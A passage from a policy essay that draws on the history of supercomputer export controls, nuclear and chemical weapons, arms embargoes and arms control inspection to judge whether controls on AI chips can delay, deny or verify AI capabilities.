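Finding the lower limit took judgement, because controllability is a matter of degree. A computer is hard to track if it is small, sold through dealers, and easy for its owner to upgrade without help. Manufacturers thought they would lose track of a model once between 200 and several thousand units were in use. One Silicon Graphics machine cost $128,000 with two processors and $1.2 million with eighteen. A customer could buy the small version of such a machine without a special licence and add processors later. Goodman and colleagues assumed that such models became uncontrollable about two years after they first went on sale.

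To find the upper limit, they reviewed about 700 uses of fast computers in the Defense Department and asked some of the engineers what was the least powerful computer that would do the job. Several famous weapons needed very little computing power. Lockheed designed the F-117A stealth aircraft on a 189-Mtops machine, but its senior scientists thought 0.8 Mtops would have been just enough.

| Military use | Minimum performance (Mtops) | Could controls still deny it in mid-1995? |
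|---|---|---|
| First-generation nuclear weapon | None, since mechanical calculators were enough | No |
| F-117A stealth aircraft | 0.8 | No |
| A design for a new strike aircraft | 3,485 | No |
| Radar image processing, acoustic sensor development | About 7,000 | Yes, until about 1997 |
| Military weather forecasting, defence against anti-ship missiles | About 10,000 | Yes, until about 1998 |

The traditional reasons for controls on supercomputers were nuclear weapons and code-breaking, but these largely no longer applied. Designing an advanced nuclear weapon required data from test explosions, which no computer could replace. Breaking a code by trying every key was easy to divide among many ordinary computers.

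The researchers put the lower limit at about 4,200 Mtops in mid-1995 and the upper limit at about 7,000, so a useful threshold was still possible. They expected the lower limit to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before 2000.

This calculation gives the last two dates in the table. Suppose a military use needs performance U, the lower limit starts at L and grows by a factor of g each year, and better software reduces the performance needed by a factor of a each year. The controls stop denying that use after T years, where L × g^T = U / a^T, so T = ln(U/L) / (ln g + ln a). The forecast implies that g was about 1.35. Without better software (a = 1), the controls would stop denying the first group of uses after 1.7 years and the second after 2.9. If software improved by 10 per cent a year, they would stop denying the second group about eight months sooner.

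The study had only about three months to collect its evidence, so most of its data on applications, all from the United States, recorded the computers people used rather than the minimum they needed. Scientists with worse hardware may find methods that need less computing power, which would make the interval narrower than it looked.

### India's PARAM

India got around the controls by building a supercomputer from parts it could buy. Its weather service had installed an American Cray X-MP in 1986, but the security conditions kept other scientists from using it. Indian engineers decided to build their own because of the price of foreign supercomputers and the conditions attached to them.

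India had no suitable chip industry, so the engineers connected commercially available foreign processors, including Intel's i860. In 1992 they introduced the PARAM 8600, which had 64 processors and a peak speed of 1.5 billion calculations a second. That was nearly eight times the speed that the United States and Japan then used to define a supercomputer. By 1995 more than 30 PARAM systems were running in India and abroad, including in Canada, Germany and Britain.

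PARAM's peak speed overstated its usefulness, because programmers had to divide each problem among many processors. More than a hundred software developers worked on this at the Indian centre that developed PARAM. Western companies were also learning to combine processors. By 1995, the fastest Western machines whose export Goodman and his colleagues considered impossible to control were faster than most, if not all, computers designed outside the West. India no longer depended on American conditions, but it had not gained a lasting lead over the machines it could soon have bought.

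Huawei is now trying something similar by linking hundreds of its own weaker chips. Its task is harder than the PARAM team's, because today's controls cover the chips, the memory and the machines that make them. India's success is therefore strong evidence against controlling only finished computers, but less so against controlling the whole supply chain.

### How ordinary computers overtook the rules

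The government raised its thresholds as computers improved. It set the threshold for a supercomputer at 195 Mtops in 1991 and 1,500 in 1994, and from January 1996 it allowed most exports up to 2,000 without a licence. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called fixed thresholds obsolete, though the appendix was not a statement of the main panel's views.

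The 1995 study's forecasts held up fairly well. The Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called, later confirmed that computers above 2,000 Mtops had become widely available by 1997, as the study had predicted, though this was an easier test than the forecast of 7,500 Mtops. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, report that most new desktop computers in 2004 reached between 6,000 and 12,000 Mtops. Nine years after the study, an ordinary office computer therefore had about the nominal speed that the first group of controllable military uses had required.

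In *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), Goodman, Wolcott and Homer repeated the test and found that the controls were still viable but much weaker than before. Many military uses still needed fast computers, but it had become hard to find one that was extremely important, that a hostile country was likely to pursue effectively, and that would be badly hampered without computers the government could still control.

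The test also left the lower limit open to argument. GAO's *Export Controls*, a 2000 report by Congress's auditors, criticized the government for justifying higher thresholds by calling computers "widely available" and "uncontrollable" without clearly defining either term. The auditors therefore could not judge whether the July 1999 increase was warranted. Computer makers wanted higher thresholds and could lobby over how to interpret the vague standard.

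Congress was slower to give up the controls on supercomputers, which stayed in force for years after they had stopped denying buyers much. In 1997 it passed rules on licences, advance notice and checks after delivery. Critics said the checks did not reveal what buyers were doing with the machines, but in 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the rules.

Mtops was also a poor measure of what a computer could do. It ignored memory and the speed of connections between machines, and there was no approved way to calculate it for a network of ordinary computers. Manufacturers can design around any simple technical limit, and Nvidia did so by exploiting a similar weakness in the first rule on AI chips.

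### The same test for AI chips

Chip controls no longer delay misuse of an existing model, because running Kimi K3 takes far fewer chips than the threshold in the remote-access rule. The government could lower the threshold, but it would then have to track customers as small as an ordinary software company.

Training a model like K3 takes more compute, but perhaps not enough for the controls to stop China from training one. Even Epoch AI's low estimate of the compute smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 is about 16 times Unemployment Labs' highest estimate for K3's final training run. A small country or company without smugglers, foreign data centres or a chip industry might still be unable to get enough.

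Designing a particular stealth aircraft never requires a faster computer than it did the first time, but a company that wants to match the newest AI model needs more computing power each year. Chip controls can therefore keep a company behind the frontier, as Pilz, Heim and Brown's argument implies, even if it eventually gains each particular capability.

The formula gives a rough estimate of how soon a group could reach a fixed capability. Suppose the group's budget stays the same, but the computing power it can buy doubles every two years (g = 1.41) and better methods triple what each chip achieves every year (a = 3). A capability that now takes ten times as much compute as the group can afford would come within reach in about 19 months. Most of that gain would come from better methods, which export controls on chips do not cover.

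### Did nuclear supplies spread nuclear weapons?

Supply restrictions have a longer history for nuclear weapons, and several researchers have tested statistically how much those restrictions mattered. They usually treat each country in each year as one observation and look for conditions that made a weapons programme or a finished weapon more likely.

Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke's *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2007) models both countries' opportunity to build nuclear weapons (technical ability, economic capacity and the spread of nuclear knowledge) and their willingness to do so (foreign threats, domestic politics and treaty commitments). Foreign threats and technical ability helped to predict which countries started weapons programmes, while foreign threats, economic capacity and domestic politics helped to predict which ones had weapons. If these results are right,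 a study of only supply or only motive would miss much of the explanation for proliferation.

Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) found that countries were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons if foreign suppliers had helped them design weapons, provided weapons-grade material, or helped build the plants that produce it. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) found that agreements on peaceful nuclear cooperation also made weapons more likely, especially for countries facing security threats. Civilian programmes train engineers and provide equipment that a government can later use for weapons.

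These findings support supply controls, but they may overstate the effect of nuclear help because countries do not receive it at random. Governments that want a bomb look harder for help, and suppliers may prefer partners able to use it. Suppose 10 of 100 countries want nuclear weapons, half of those 10 succeed, and foreign help makes no difference. If 8 of the 10 get help, along with 2 of the other 90, then 4 of the 10 countries with help will succeed, compared with 1 of the 90 without it. Help will then seem to make success 36 times as likely.

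Researchers try to correct for this by comparing countries with similar threats and technical ability, but nobody can measure a secret ambition directly. Only ten countries have built nuclear weapons, so a few disputed cases can change the results. Alexander Montgomery and Scott Sagan raised such problems in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation* (2009), including uncertainty about when programmes began and ended. Mark Bell's *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2016) tested many proposed causes in different combinations and found that few predicted proliferation reliably.

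Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) also challenges the claim that civilian nuclear help leads to weapons. Miller accepts that nuclear power gives a country skills useful for making weapons, but finds that countries with power programmes have not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire them. He suggests that such programmes also bring closer scrutiny and make sanctions more damaging. The evidence is therefore stronger for restricting enrichment plants and weapon designs than for restricting all nuclear technology.

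### Management, simple designs and detours

Jacques Hymans's *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) explains why some governments fail to build nuclear weapons even with money and equipment. He argues that nuclear programmes do best when leaders let scientists work as professionals, and that many later programmes suffered because rulers interfered. In his account, Saddam Hussein's government mismanaged and intimidated Iraq's scientists, whereas China's leaders gave theirs more protection.

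The comparison does not fully separate the effects of management from those of supply. China had Soviet help before the two countries fell out, and war and inspections ended Iraq's programme before it could finish. Still, Libya's experience supports Hymans. Libya bought centrifuge parts and a weapon design on the black market, but it lacked an organisation that could make use of them and never built a working enrichment plant. It gave up the attempt in 2003.

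Scott Kemp questions supply controls on technical grounds in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014). Gas centrifuges spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the kind of uranium that bombs need. The most efficient ones require special materials, but Kemp argues that a small team with fairly ordinary tools can build an early, simple design that is good enough for a weapons programme. In terms of the interval test, the minimum requirement has fallen below what suppliers can control. He concludes that governments should pay more attention to why countries want nuclear weapons.

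Kemp's argument is persuasive for countries with competent engineers. But Pakistan and Iran both relied on foreign designs and bought parts abroad, so even a technology that a country could develop alone may be much easier to import. His argument also fits AI chips poorly, because no small workshop can make an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, and China has not produced a substitute despite large investments. Downloaded model weights are closer to Kemp's simple centrifuge, though copying them is far easier than building a centrifuge.

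Lisa Langdon Koch's *Frustration and Delay* (2019) argues that controls can slow a nuclear weapons programme and change its course even when they don't stop it. For example, France withdrew in the late 1970s from a deal to build Pakistan a plant for extracting plutonium. Pakistan was already working on uranium centrifuges, using designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands, and it relied on those for its first bombs instead.

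A country that works around restrictions can develop skills it would not otherwise have developed. Pakistan, for example, later became a source of centrifuge technology for other countries, including Libya. Controls on AI chips may be having a similar effect on Huawei.

### Arms embargoes

The results of embargoes on ordinary weapons seem to depend heavily on enforcement. *United Nations Arms Embargoes* (2007), a study by researchers from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and Uppsala University, examined separately whether embargoes reduced the flow of arms and whether the targets changed their behaviour. Behaviour improved in only a minority of cases, and more often where UN peacekeepers were present. Peacekeepers may have made smuggling harder, but they may also have calmed the conflict in other ways.

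Later studies are somewhat more favourable. Jennifer Erickson's *Stopping the Legal Flow of Weapons* (2013) found that governments generally reduced their arms exports to embargoed countries. Lisa Hultman and Dursun Peksen's *Successful or Counterproductive Coercion?* (2017) linked arms embargoes in force during African civil wars to less violence, but threats of embargoes to more violence. This is possibly because a threat gives fighters time to attack or stock up before supplies stop, much as Chinese companies bought memory chips ahead of the 2024 controls.

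An embargo also does not remove the weapons each side already has. During the war in Bosnia, the UN embargo covered the whole of the former Yugoslavia, but Bosnian Serb forces had inherited heavy weapons from the Yugoslav army. The Bosnian government had far fewer and could not legally buy more. A restriction that applies equally to everyone can therefore favour whoever has the larger stock when it begins.

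A long UN arms embargo made South Africa pay more for some equipment and go without other kinds. But South Africa responded by expanding its own arms industry and, like India with PARAM, eventually exported what others had refused to sell it.

### Delay, cost and prevention

The evidence is strongest for delay. Soviet computers stayed behind American ones, and Pakistan had to find another way to build a bomb. Nobody can say exactly how much of each delay came from the controls, because weak industries and poor management also slowed these programmes. The statistical studies find that foreign help speeds up nuclear programmes, which is plausible, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

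Export controls can delay the spread of a technology for longer than some historical accounts suggest. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) argues that such controls have had little long-run success. Its main example is Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery during the industrial revolution, which did not keep the machines from the United States or continental Europe. But a skilled mechanic could emigrate and rebuild a spinning machine, while a Soviet engineer who understood a Cray supercomputer still needed a chip industry to make one. Chinese engineers who understand Nvidia's chips have a similar problem.

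There is also good evidence that restrictions raise costs, and for AI chips part of the increase can be measured. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared Nvidia's B300 with the best chips that China could legally buy. The B300 had 23.6 times the processing performance of the H20, the best chip allowed under the rules of early 2025. Permission to sell the H200 cut the gap to 3.54 times. The gap in performance per dollar was smaller, and fell from 5.16 times to 2.57. For a buyer who can connect many weaker chips, as India's engineers did, the control therefore acts partly as a price increase. The comparison uses Nvidia's chips and release prices, so it leaves out what smugglers charge and what Huawei can supply.

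Prevention is rarer than delay and usually requires something else to change during the delay. For example, a government may lose interest, fall from power or accept a deal. If the chance of such a change were 5 per cent each year, a five-year delay would give a 23 per cent chance that the programme ends before it succeeds, while a three-month delay would give about 1 per cent. Nuclear controls have sometimes delayed programmes by years. The estimated delay from AI chip controls, two to three and a half months, is much too short to rely on such a change.

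## Did the size of a stockpile decide whether weapons were used?

Governments have often left enormous stockpiles of weapons unused, and attackers have sometimes done harm with very small ones. Stockpile size has mattered most in long wars, when armies fired ammunition faster than factories could replace it.

### Gas in the Second World War

Armies released more than 100,000 tonnes of poison gas in the First World War, killing about 90,000 people. The main European powers prepared to use gas again in the Second. Germany made about 12,000 tonnes of tabun, a nerve agent deadlier than any gas the Allies had. But apart from a few isolated incidents, the European armies did not use gas against each other on the battlefield.

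Germany kept the gas it had made for its army in storage, though it had no general objection to killing with gas. At Auschwitz it murdered close to a million people, most of them Jews, with Zyklon B, a pesticide already on sale before the war.

Researchers explain the restraint between the armies mainly by deterrence, military culture or a norm against gas.

| Explanation | When gas should stay unused | Evidence for | Evidence against |
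|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | The enemy can reply with gas | Italy used gas in Ethiopia, and Japan used it in China, where neither expected a reply in kind | Fear of retaliation did not stop the bombing of cities |
| Military culture | Gas does not suit the way a service wants to fight | British and German commanders played down gas incidents | The same commanders also feared retaliation |
| A norm against gas | Leaders consider gas illegitimate | American forces did not use it against Japanese troops in caves | Italy and Japan used gas despite the norm |

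Deterrence depends on what each side believes about the other's stock. Otto Ambros, a German chemist, testified after the war that he had told Hitler in 1943 that the Allies could probably make nerve agents too. He was wrong, but his mistake may have helped keep Germany from using its own nerve agent, tabun. If deterrence explains Germany's restraint, large stocks on both sides make each side less likely to use them.

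Fear of retaliation can't fully explain why gas wasn't used, as Price and Tannenwald argue in *Norms and Deterrence*. Both sides bombed cities and sank merchant ships even though they knew the enemy could do the same. The United States also didn't use gas against Japan, although it would have been very effective in the caves and tunnels of the Pacific islands. Price and Tannenwald say that Japan posed no threat of retaliation there, which is a little too strong because Japan had gas and had used it in China. But by 1945 it could hardly have retaliated on the same scale.

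The best evidence for military culture as an explanation comes from comparing gas with two other methods that governments condemned between the wars, submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of civilians. Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, points out that Britain and Germany began the war wanting to avoid all three. The limits on submarines broke down within weeks and those on bombing within a year, while the limit on gas held. The same governments were fighting the same war, so differences in what was at stake can't explain why only the limit on gas held.

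Fleet size is a poor explanation for how submarines were used in 1939. Germany had only about 26 ocean-going submarines that September and could normally keep a third of them on patrol. Their commander, Karl Dönitz, thought he needed 300. Yet on the day Britain declared war, one of them sank the passenger liner *Athenia* against Hitler's orders, killing 112 people. That December, a British submarine surfaced and ordered the German liner *Bremen* to stop, as international law required, but a German aircraft drove the submarine off. Legro attributes the difference to training, since German crews had learned to hunt merchant ships, while the British navy thought submarines were of little use for that.

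Air forces also reacted to accidents according to what they already wanted to do. In August 1940 twelve German bombers missed their targets and hit London, killing four people. Churchill sent about 100 bombers to Berlin the next day. The British air force had believed for twenty years that bombing the enemy's homeland could win a war. The German air force mainly supported the army, and it had not responded in kind when British bombs fell on western Germany that May.

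Commanders on both sides looked for reasons not to respond to incidents involving gas. When Polish troops used mustard gas to defend a bridge at Jasło in 1939, the German army assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered it. A German general then stopped the Foreign Ministry from using the incident as propaganda. In 1943, in the Italian port of Bari, German bombs hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs. Legro reports about a thousand civilian deaths, many of them from the gas, but the Allies tried to keep the cause secret. This case is weaker evidence of restraint than the others, because the gas was the Allies' own, which gave them an obvious reason to hide it.

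Legro checked four theories of accidental escalation against seven situations from the war. His cultural theory fits all seven. The theory that armed forces generally push for escalation fits three. The theory that the confusion of battle causes escalation fits two, as does the theory that the fear of being attacked first causes it.

Legro compared only seven situations, all from one war, and he himself judged what each theory predicted. His comparison also leaves out deliberate deterrence because he was studying accidents. His 1995 book *Cooperation Under Fire* extends the argument to deliberate decisions, but he again had to infer each service's beliefs from its plans and training.

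The effects of military culture are also hard to separate from those of stockpiles, because an armed service buys what it expects to use. Britain had long-range bombers in 1940 because its air force believed in bombing, and its gas programme had received less attention for years. If a country uses a weapon it holds in large quantities, the stockpile may only be evidence that the country already intended to use it.

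Price (1997), in *The chemical weapons taboo*, attributes the restraint to a norm that set gas apart from other weapons. The norm developed partly by chance. In 1899 governments at The Hague banned gas shells, which nobody had yet made, and few delegates thought the ban important. After the First World War the American and British chemical industries exaggerated the danger of gas to win tariffs and government support, but the resulting public alarm led to new demands for a ban. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of gas in war.

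The norm against using gas had little to do with how much a weapon made people suffer. Legro notes that the Allies considered it acceptable to burn Japanese soldiers alive in caves with flamethrowers, but some considered gassing them there illegitimate. The norm also protected some people less than others. Italy defended its gas attacks in Ethiopia partly by claiming that Ethiopia was not a civilised nation.

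The effect of a norm is hard to test, since leaders with other reasons to hold back will often cite morality too. But a norm helps explain things the other accounts leave unexplained, such as why armies neglected gas after 1918 and saw its use as a special kind of escalation. All the explanations are probably partly true. In July 1944, when Britain had plenty of gas, Churchill asked his military chiefs to consider using it on German cities. They advised against it, partly because they thought ordinary bombs more effective and partly because Germany might retaliate.

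### Syria after disarmament

Syria gave up nearly all its declared chemical weapons in 2013 and 2014, but its government continued to carry out chemical attacks. In August 2013, rockets filled with sarin, a nerve agent, hit Ghouta, an area near Damascus. The US government counted more than 1,400 dead, though other counts were lower. President Obama threatened air strikes, and Syria then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under a deal between Russia and the United States. The convention bans the production, possession and use of chemical weapons. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients, the last of which left the country in June 2014 for destruction abroad.

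International investigators later blamed the Syrian government for at least nine attacks between 2014 and 2018, three with sarin and six with chlorine. Syria and Russia rejected the findings.

The sarin attacks suggest that Syria had hidden part of its stock or kept the means to make more. Investigators found that the sarin used at Khan Shaykhun in 2017 chemically matched Syria's own production. Inspectors had also complained for years about gaps in the government's declaration. President Bashar al-Assad's government had declared 27 chemical weapons sites. After it fell in December 2024, the *New York Times* reported that inspectors suspected there were more than 100 in the country.

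Disarmament could not remove chlorine because water works and factories need it, so the treaty allows countries to own chlorine and forbids only its use as a weapon. An air force that had helicopters and was willing to drop chlorine on people could therefore attack without a special stockpile.

*Nowhere to Hide* (2019), by Tobias Schneider and Theresa Lütkefend of the Global Public Policy Institute, a research group in Berlin, counted 336 chemical attacks in Syria and attributed about 98 per cent to the government. About 90 per cent of the attacks came after the one on Ghouta, but the data cover only eight months before Ghouta and more than four years after it. The monthly rate was about the same or slightly higher afterwards, so removing 1,300 tonnes from the government's stockpile evidently did not make chemical attacks less frequent.

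Disarmament probably reduced the number of people killed. Chlorine is much less deadly than sarin, and no later attack came close to the toll at Ghouta. The deadliest of them, at Khan Shaykhun, killed roughly 90 people. Fear of American air strikes may also have discouraged larger attacks. Without disarmament, Islamic State, which captured large parts of Syria in 2014 and made its own crude mustard gas, might have captured much worse weapons.

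Price's *Taboo or Not Taboo* argued in October 2013 that the outcry over Ghouta had strengthened the norm against chemical weapons. Both sides in the war denied using them, which suggested that neither thought it could defend their use. After 2013, the Syrian government kept using chemical weapons and kept denying it, so the norm still influenced its public statements but had little effect on its actions. Carnegie Council's *The Rise and Fall and Rise of Chemical Weapons* blames great-power politics for the failure to deter such attacks. Russia protected Syria at the UN Security Council and in 2017 vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate.

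The United States destroyed its last declared chemical weapon in July 2023. With that, inspectors had verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had declared. Syria had declared less than 2 per cent of that total. A country that wanted to use gas on the scale of the First World War would now have to rebuild an industry, which would be hard to do secretly.

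The Chemical Weapons Convention has led to the destruction only of weapons that member countries declared. North Korea never joined, and South Korea's government believes it has thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons. Russia finished destroying its declared stock of almost 40,000 tonnes in September 2017. Less than six months later, somebody poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, with Novichok, a nerve agent first developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed the Russian state. An assassination needs only a tiny amount of poison, so even thorough disarmament does little to prevent one.

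### Do more nuclear weapons win crises?

The United States, the only country to use nuclear weapons in war, had just two bombs ready in early August 1945 and dropped both. According to Price and Tannenwald, Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, wanted to drop as many as were ready, and planners discussed a third for late August. The world's stockpile had grown to about 70,000 warheads by 1986, but nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki.

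The small stockpile did limit the United States at first. It still had only 13 bombs in 1947, and Price and Tannenwald list the shortage among the reasons it did not use them in some early crises. The shortage soon ended, but the United States continued to hold back because of moral concerns, the opinion of allies and, later, the fear of Soviet retaliation.

A larger arsenal might still help a country get its way without using it. Two studies in the January 2013 issue of the journal *International Organization* reached opposite conclusions on this. Kroenig's *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* found that the country with more warheads was more likely to win a crisis. Sechser and Fuhrmann's *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* found that threats from countries with nuclear weapons were no more likely to succeed than threats from countries without them.

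| | Kroenig | Sechser and Fuhrmann |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 20 crises between nuclear-armed countries, giving 52 observations | More than 200 threats between 1918 and 2001, by countries with and without nuclear weapons |
| Main measure of strength | More warheads than the opponent | Having nuclear weapons |
| Success | Achieving the country's main goals, which may include keeping things as they are | The target gives in to a demand to change something |
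| Finding | The larger arsenal tends to win | Nuclear weapons make no clear difference |

Kroenig's explanation is that a crisis between nuclear powers is a contest in taking risks. Suppose a leader values winning at V, conceding at 0 and nuclear war at −C. Standing firm makes sense as long as the chance of war is below V/(V + C). If V is 10 and C is 1,000, the leader can accept a risk of about 1 per cent. If a larger arsenal could destroy enough enemy missiles to reduce C to 500, the acceptable risk would rise to about 2 per cent, and the opponent would be more likely to back down first.

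By the same formula, caring twice as much about the outcome has the same effect as halving the cost of war. A poorly armed country defending something vital can therefore outlast a well-armed one with less at stake. Extra warheads help only if they reduce the damage. If the enemy can hide enough missiles to destroy the country anyway, C hardly changes. *Survivability Not Superiority*, by Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev, therefore emphasizes whether an arsenal can survive an attack.

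Sechser and Fuhrmann reason that a threat works best if the country making it can seize what it wants or can punish the other side without much harm to itself. Nuclear weapons allow neither, because they would ruin a disputed territory, and using them over a minor demand would harm the attacker far more than winning the demand would help. So the target often doesn't believe the threat.

The studies disagree partly because they count different things. If one nuclear power demands that another leave a city and the other stays, Kroenig counts a success for the defender, while Sechser and Fuhrmann count a failed threat. Both results could be largely correct if nuclear weapons are good for protecting what a country already has but poor for taking something from others.

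Kroenig's result also rests on few cases. His 52 observations cover only 26 contests in 20 crises, because he counts each contest once from each side. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 shows how hard such cases are to interpret. The United States had about eight times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, which agreed to remove its missiles from Cuba. But the United States also had far stronger conventional forces nearby, and it secretly agreed to withdraw missiles of its own from Turkey. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a later chapter by Kroenig, reports that countries with the larger arsenal were over ten times as likely to achieve their basic goals, but with so few cases that estimate is much less certain than it sounds.

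Kroenig has doubts about his opponents' data. In a later online debate, he objected that even ordinary military strength made no difference in the data to whether a country's demands succeeded, which he found implausible. Sechser and Fuhrmann answered that stronger countries may simply demand more. A country that demands a fishing ground when it is weak and a whole province when it is strong might succeed about equally often, even though its strength has gained it a great deal.

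Countries also choose which crises to enter. Suppose a stronger and a weaker country have 100 disputes, and the weaker one gives way immediately in 60. The other 40 become crises because the weaker country cares unusually strongly about them, and it wins 20. The stronger country gets its way in 80 of the 100 disputes, but a study of only the crises would find that it won half. For this reason Downes and Glaser, in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, consider the whole debate misleading. They argue that countries that stay in a crisis are usually well matched, so nobody can predict the winner from their arsenals. They treat surprise threats separately, because the target had no chance to stay out.

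Bell and Macdonald's *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) adds that different crises work in different ways, so the results depend on which cases researchers choose and how they code them. The most reasonable conclusion is that a larger arsenal may help somewhat in a confrontation between nuclear powers but does not reliably make other countries obey.

### Aum Shinrikyo

In the early 1990s, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill large numbers of people and had the money and buildings to attempt it, but its biological weapons failed. It recruited scientists, bought equipment through its own companies and tried several times to spread disease or toxins in and around Tokyo. Nobody is known to have died from these attempts.

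Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed former members in prison for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a study for the Center for a New American Security. They found that the sect's biologists lacked experience with the work they were attempting and did not recognise some of their mistakes. Its leaders valued loyalty over competence and kept the work within a small group, so few people could have noticed a problem.

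The sect did better with chemical weapons, which Danzig and colleagues conclude were easier for it to develop. Its sarin attacks in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed about 20 people and injured thousands. Aum had built a factory to make sarin by the tonne, but it never worked as intended. Members hurriedly made a small, poor-quality batch for the subway attack.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) finds similar problems in state programmes. Much of the necessary skill cannot be fully conveyed in written instructions, so people learn it through practice and by working beside someone who already has it. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet staff at one site could have great difficulty repeating another site's results. Secrecy made this worse by keeping specialists from talking to each other. Iraq's programme also suffered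 from poor management.

An experienced person may need very little material to do harm. In 2001 letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist who had worked with anthrax for years in an army laboratory. He died before any trial, and a scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove the case. If the FBI was right, one skilled employee did more harm with a few envelopes of anthrax than Aum did with its biological programme.

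Another group might succeed where Aum failed. Danzig and colleagues stress that Aum's members kept working despite accidents and setbacks, and that the police left them alone for a surprisingly long time. With a few more years, they might have learned from their mistakes. An AI model that could explain what had gone wrong might speed up that learning, though the 2025 trial with laboratory novices found no clear benefit.

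### Artillery shells in Ukraine

Ukraine's war against Russia is the clearest case of a limited supply of weapons restricting what commanders could do. In early 2024 the Ukrainian defence minister, Rustem Umerov, told allies that his army needed at least 6,000 artillery shells a day and could fire no more than 2,000, according to Bloomberg. General Christopher Cavoli, the American commander in Europe, told Congress that April that Russia was firing five times as many shells as Ukraine. He expected the ratio to reach ten to one within weeks if American aid did not resume.

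Ukrainian gunners had to let some targets go to save shells for more urgent ones. The shell shortage contributed to the loss of the town of Avdiivka in February 2024, although Ukraine was also short of soldiers and Russian aircraft were dropping heavy guided bombs on its positions.

Peacetime shell production could not keep up with the war. When Russia invaded in 2022, the United States was making about 14,000 shells of the main Western type a month. At 6,000 shells a day, a month's output would last Ukraine just over two days. The European Union promised a million shells by March 2024 and delivered about half of them on time.

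How long an army can keep up its rate of fire depends on both stocks and production. If it has S shells, fires u a day and receives p a day, its stock lasts S/(u − p) days. An army with 300,000 shells that fires 6,000 a day and receives 2,000 a day has enough for 75 days. If deliveries double to 4,000 a day, the stock lasts 150 days. Once the stock runs out, the army can fire only what arrives each day, even if it wants to fire more.

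Even in Ukraine, decisions affected the supply of shells. A large American aid package was stuck in Congress for months until April 2024, so Ukraine's supply depended on votes in Washington as well as on factories. The shortage also changed a decision about use. In July 2023 President Biden agreed to send cluster munitions because Ukraine was running out of ordinary shells. These weapons scatter many small bombs, and more than 100 countries have agreed to ban them. Ukraine also turned to cheap drones, which could do some but not all of the artillery's work.

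The size of a stockpile matters most when using the weapons depletes it and a country has already decided to fight. Both conditions held in Ukraine, so every additional shipment of shells let commanders fire more the next day. In 1944, doubling Britain's stock of poison gas would not have made the country more likely to use it, because its military chiefs did not want to.

AI chips meet the first condition only in part. A chip still works after it has been used to train a model or plan an attack, so its owner does not run out of chips the way a gunner runs out of shells. But a shortage of chips would limit an army that has already decided to use AI for hacking or large-scale video analysis, much as a shortage of shells limits artillery fire.

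## Could AI chips be counted and inspected as weapons are?

Governments could probably count the large data centres that train frontier models, much as they once counted battleships. Checking what the chips inside are doing is harder, and nobody knows how to prove that a dangerous model no longer exists. A treaty would therefore have to prevent anyone from training one.

### Why arms control is rare

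Rivals that cut their forces together could keep the same balance of power for less money, yet they seldom agree to do so. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that inspection is much of the reason. Each side wants proof that the other is complying, but the visits that provide it may also reveal weak defences or empty stores. A deal needs inspections thorough enough to catch cheating but not so revealing that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement.

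In a simplified version of the model, a state that secretly builds a banned weapon succeeds in a given period with probability λ, and its rival detects the attempt with probability τ. The state complies with the deal if [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k, where S is the most the deal can offer the state, G is the gain from having the weapon, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, since the deal ends if the rival detects the attempt or if the finished weapon appears.

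If S is 10, G is 100, k is 2 and λ is 10 per cent, the rival has to detect at least 78 per cent of attempts. If the weapon takes longer to build, so that λ is 5 per cent, detecting 26 per cent is enough. Weapons that are slow to build and easy to detect are therefore much easier to limit.

Battleships took years to build in open shipyards, so spies and newspapers could count them, and the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited them without any inspectors. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors. The British Admiralty opposed inspection partly because some of its stocks had fallen dangerously low and it did not want other countries to know.

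Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. The security office that hid those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was helping his opponents. Full inspection might have prevented the 2003 war, but it could also have helped his enemies overthrow him.

Good technical design can reduce this conflict. In the 1980s, American negotiators demanded access to Soviet missile sites anywhere and at any time, then realised that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own factories. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty allowed narrower inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones.

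Coe and Vaynman's theory fits these cases well, but they chose the cases, and a government that doesn't want a deal for other reasons can always cite the risk of spying.

### Where AI chips fit

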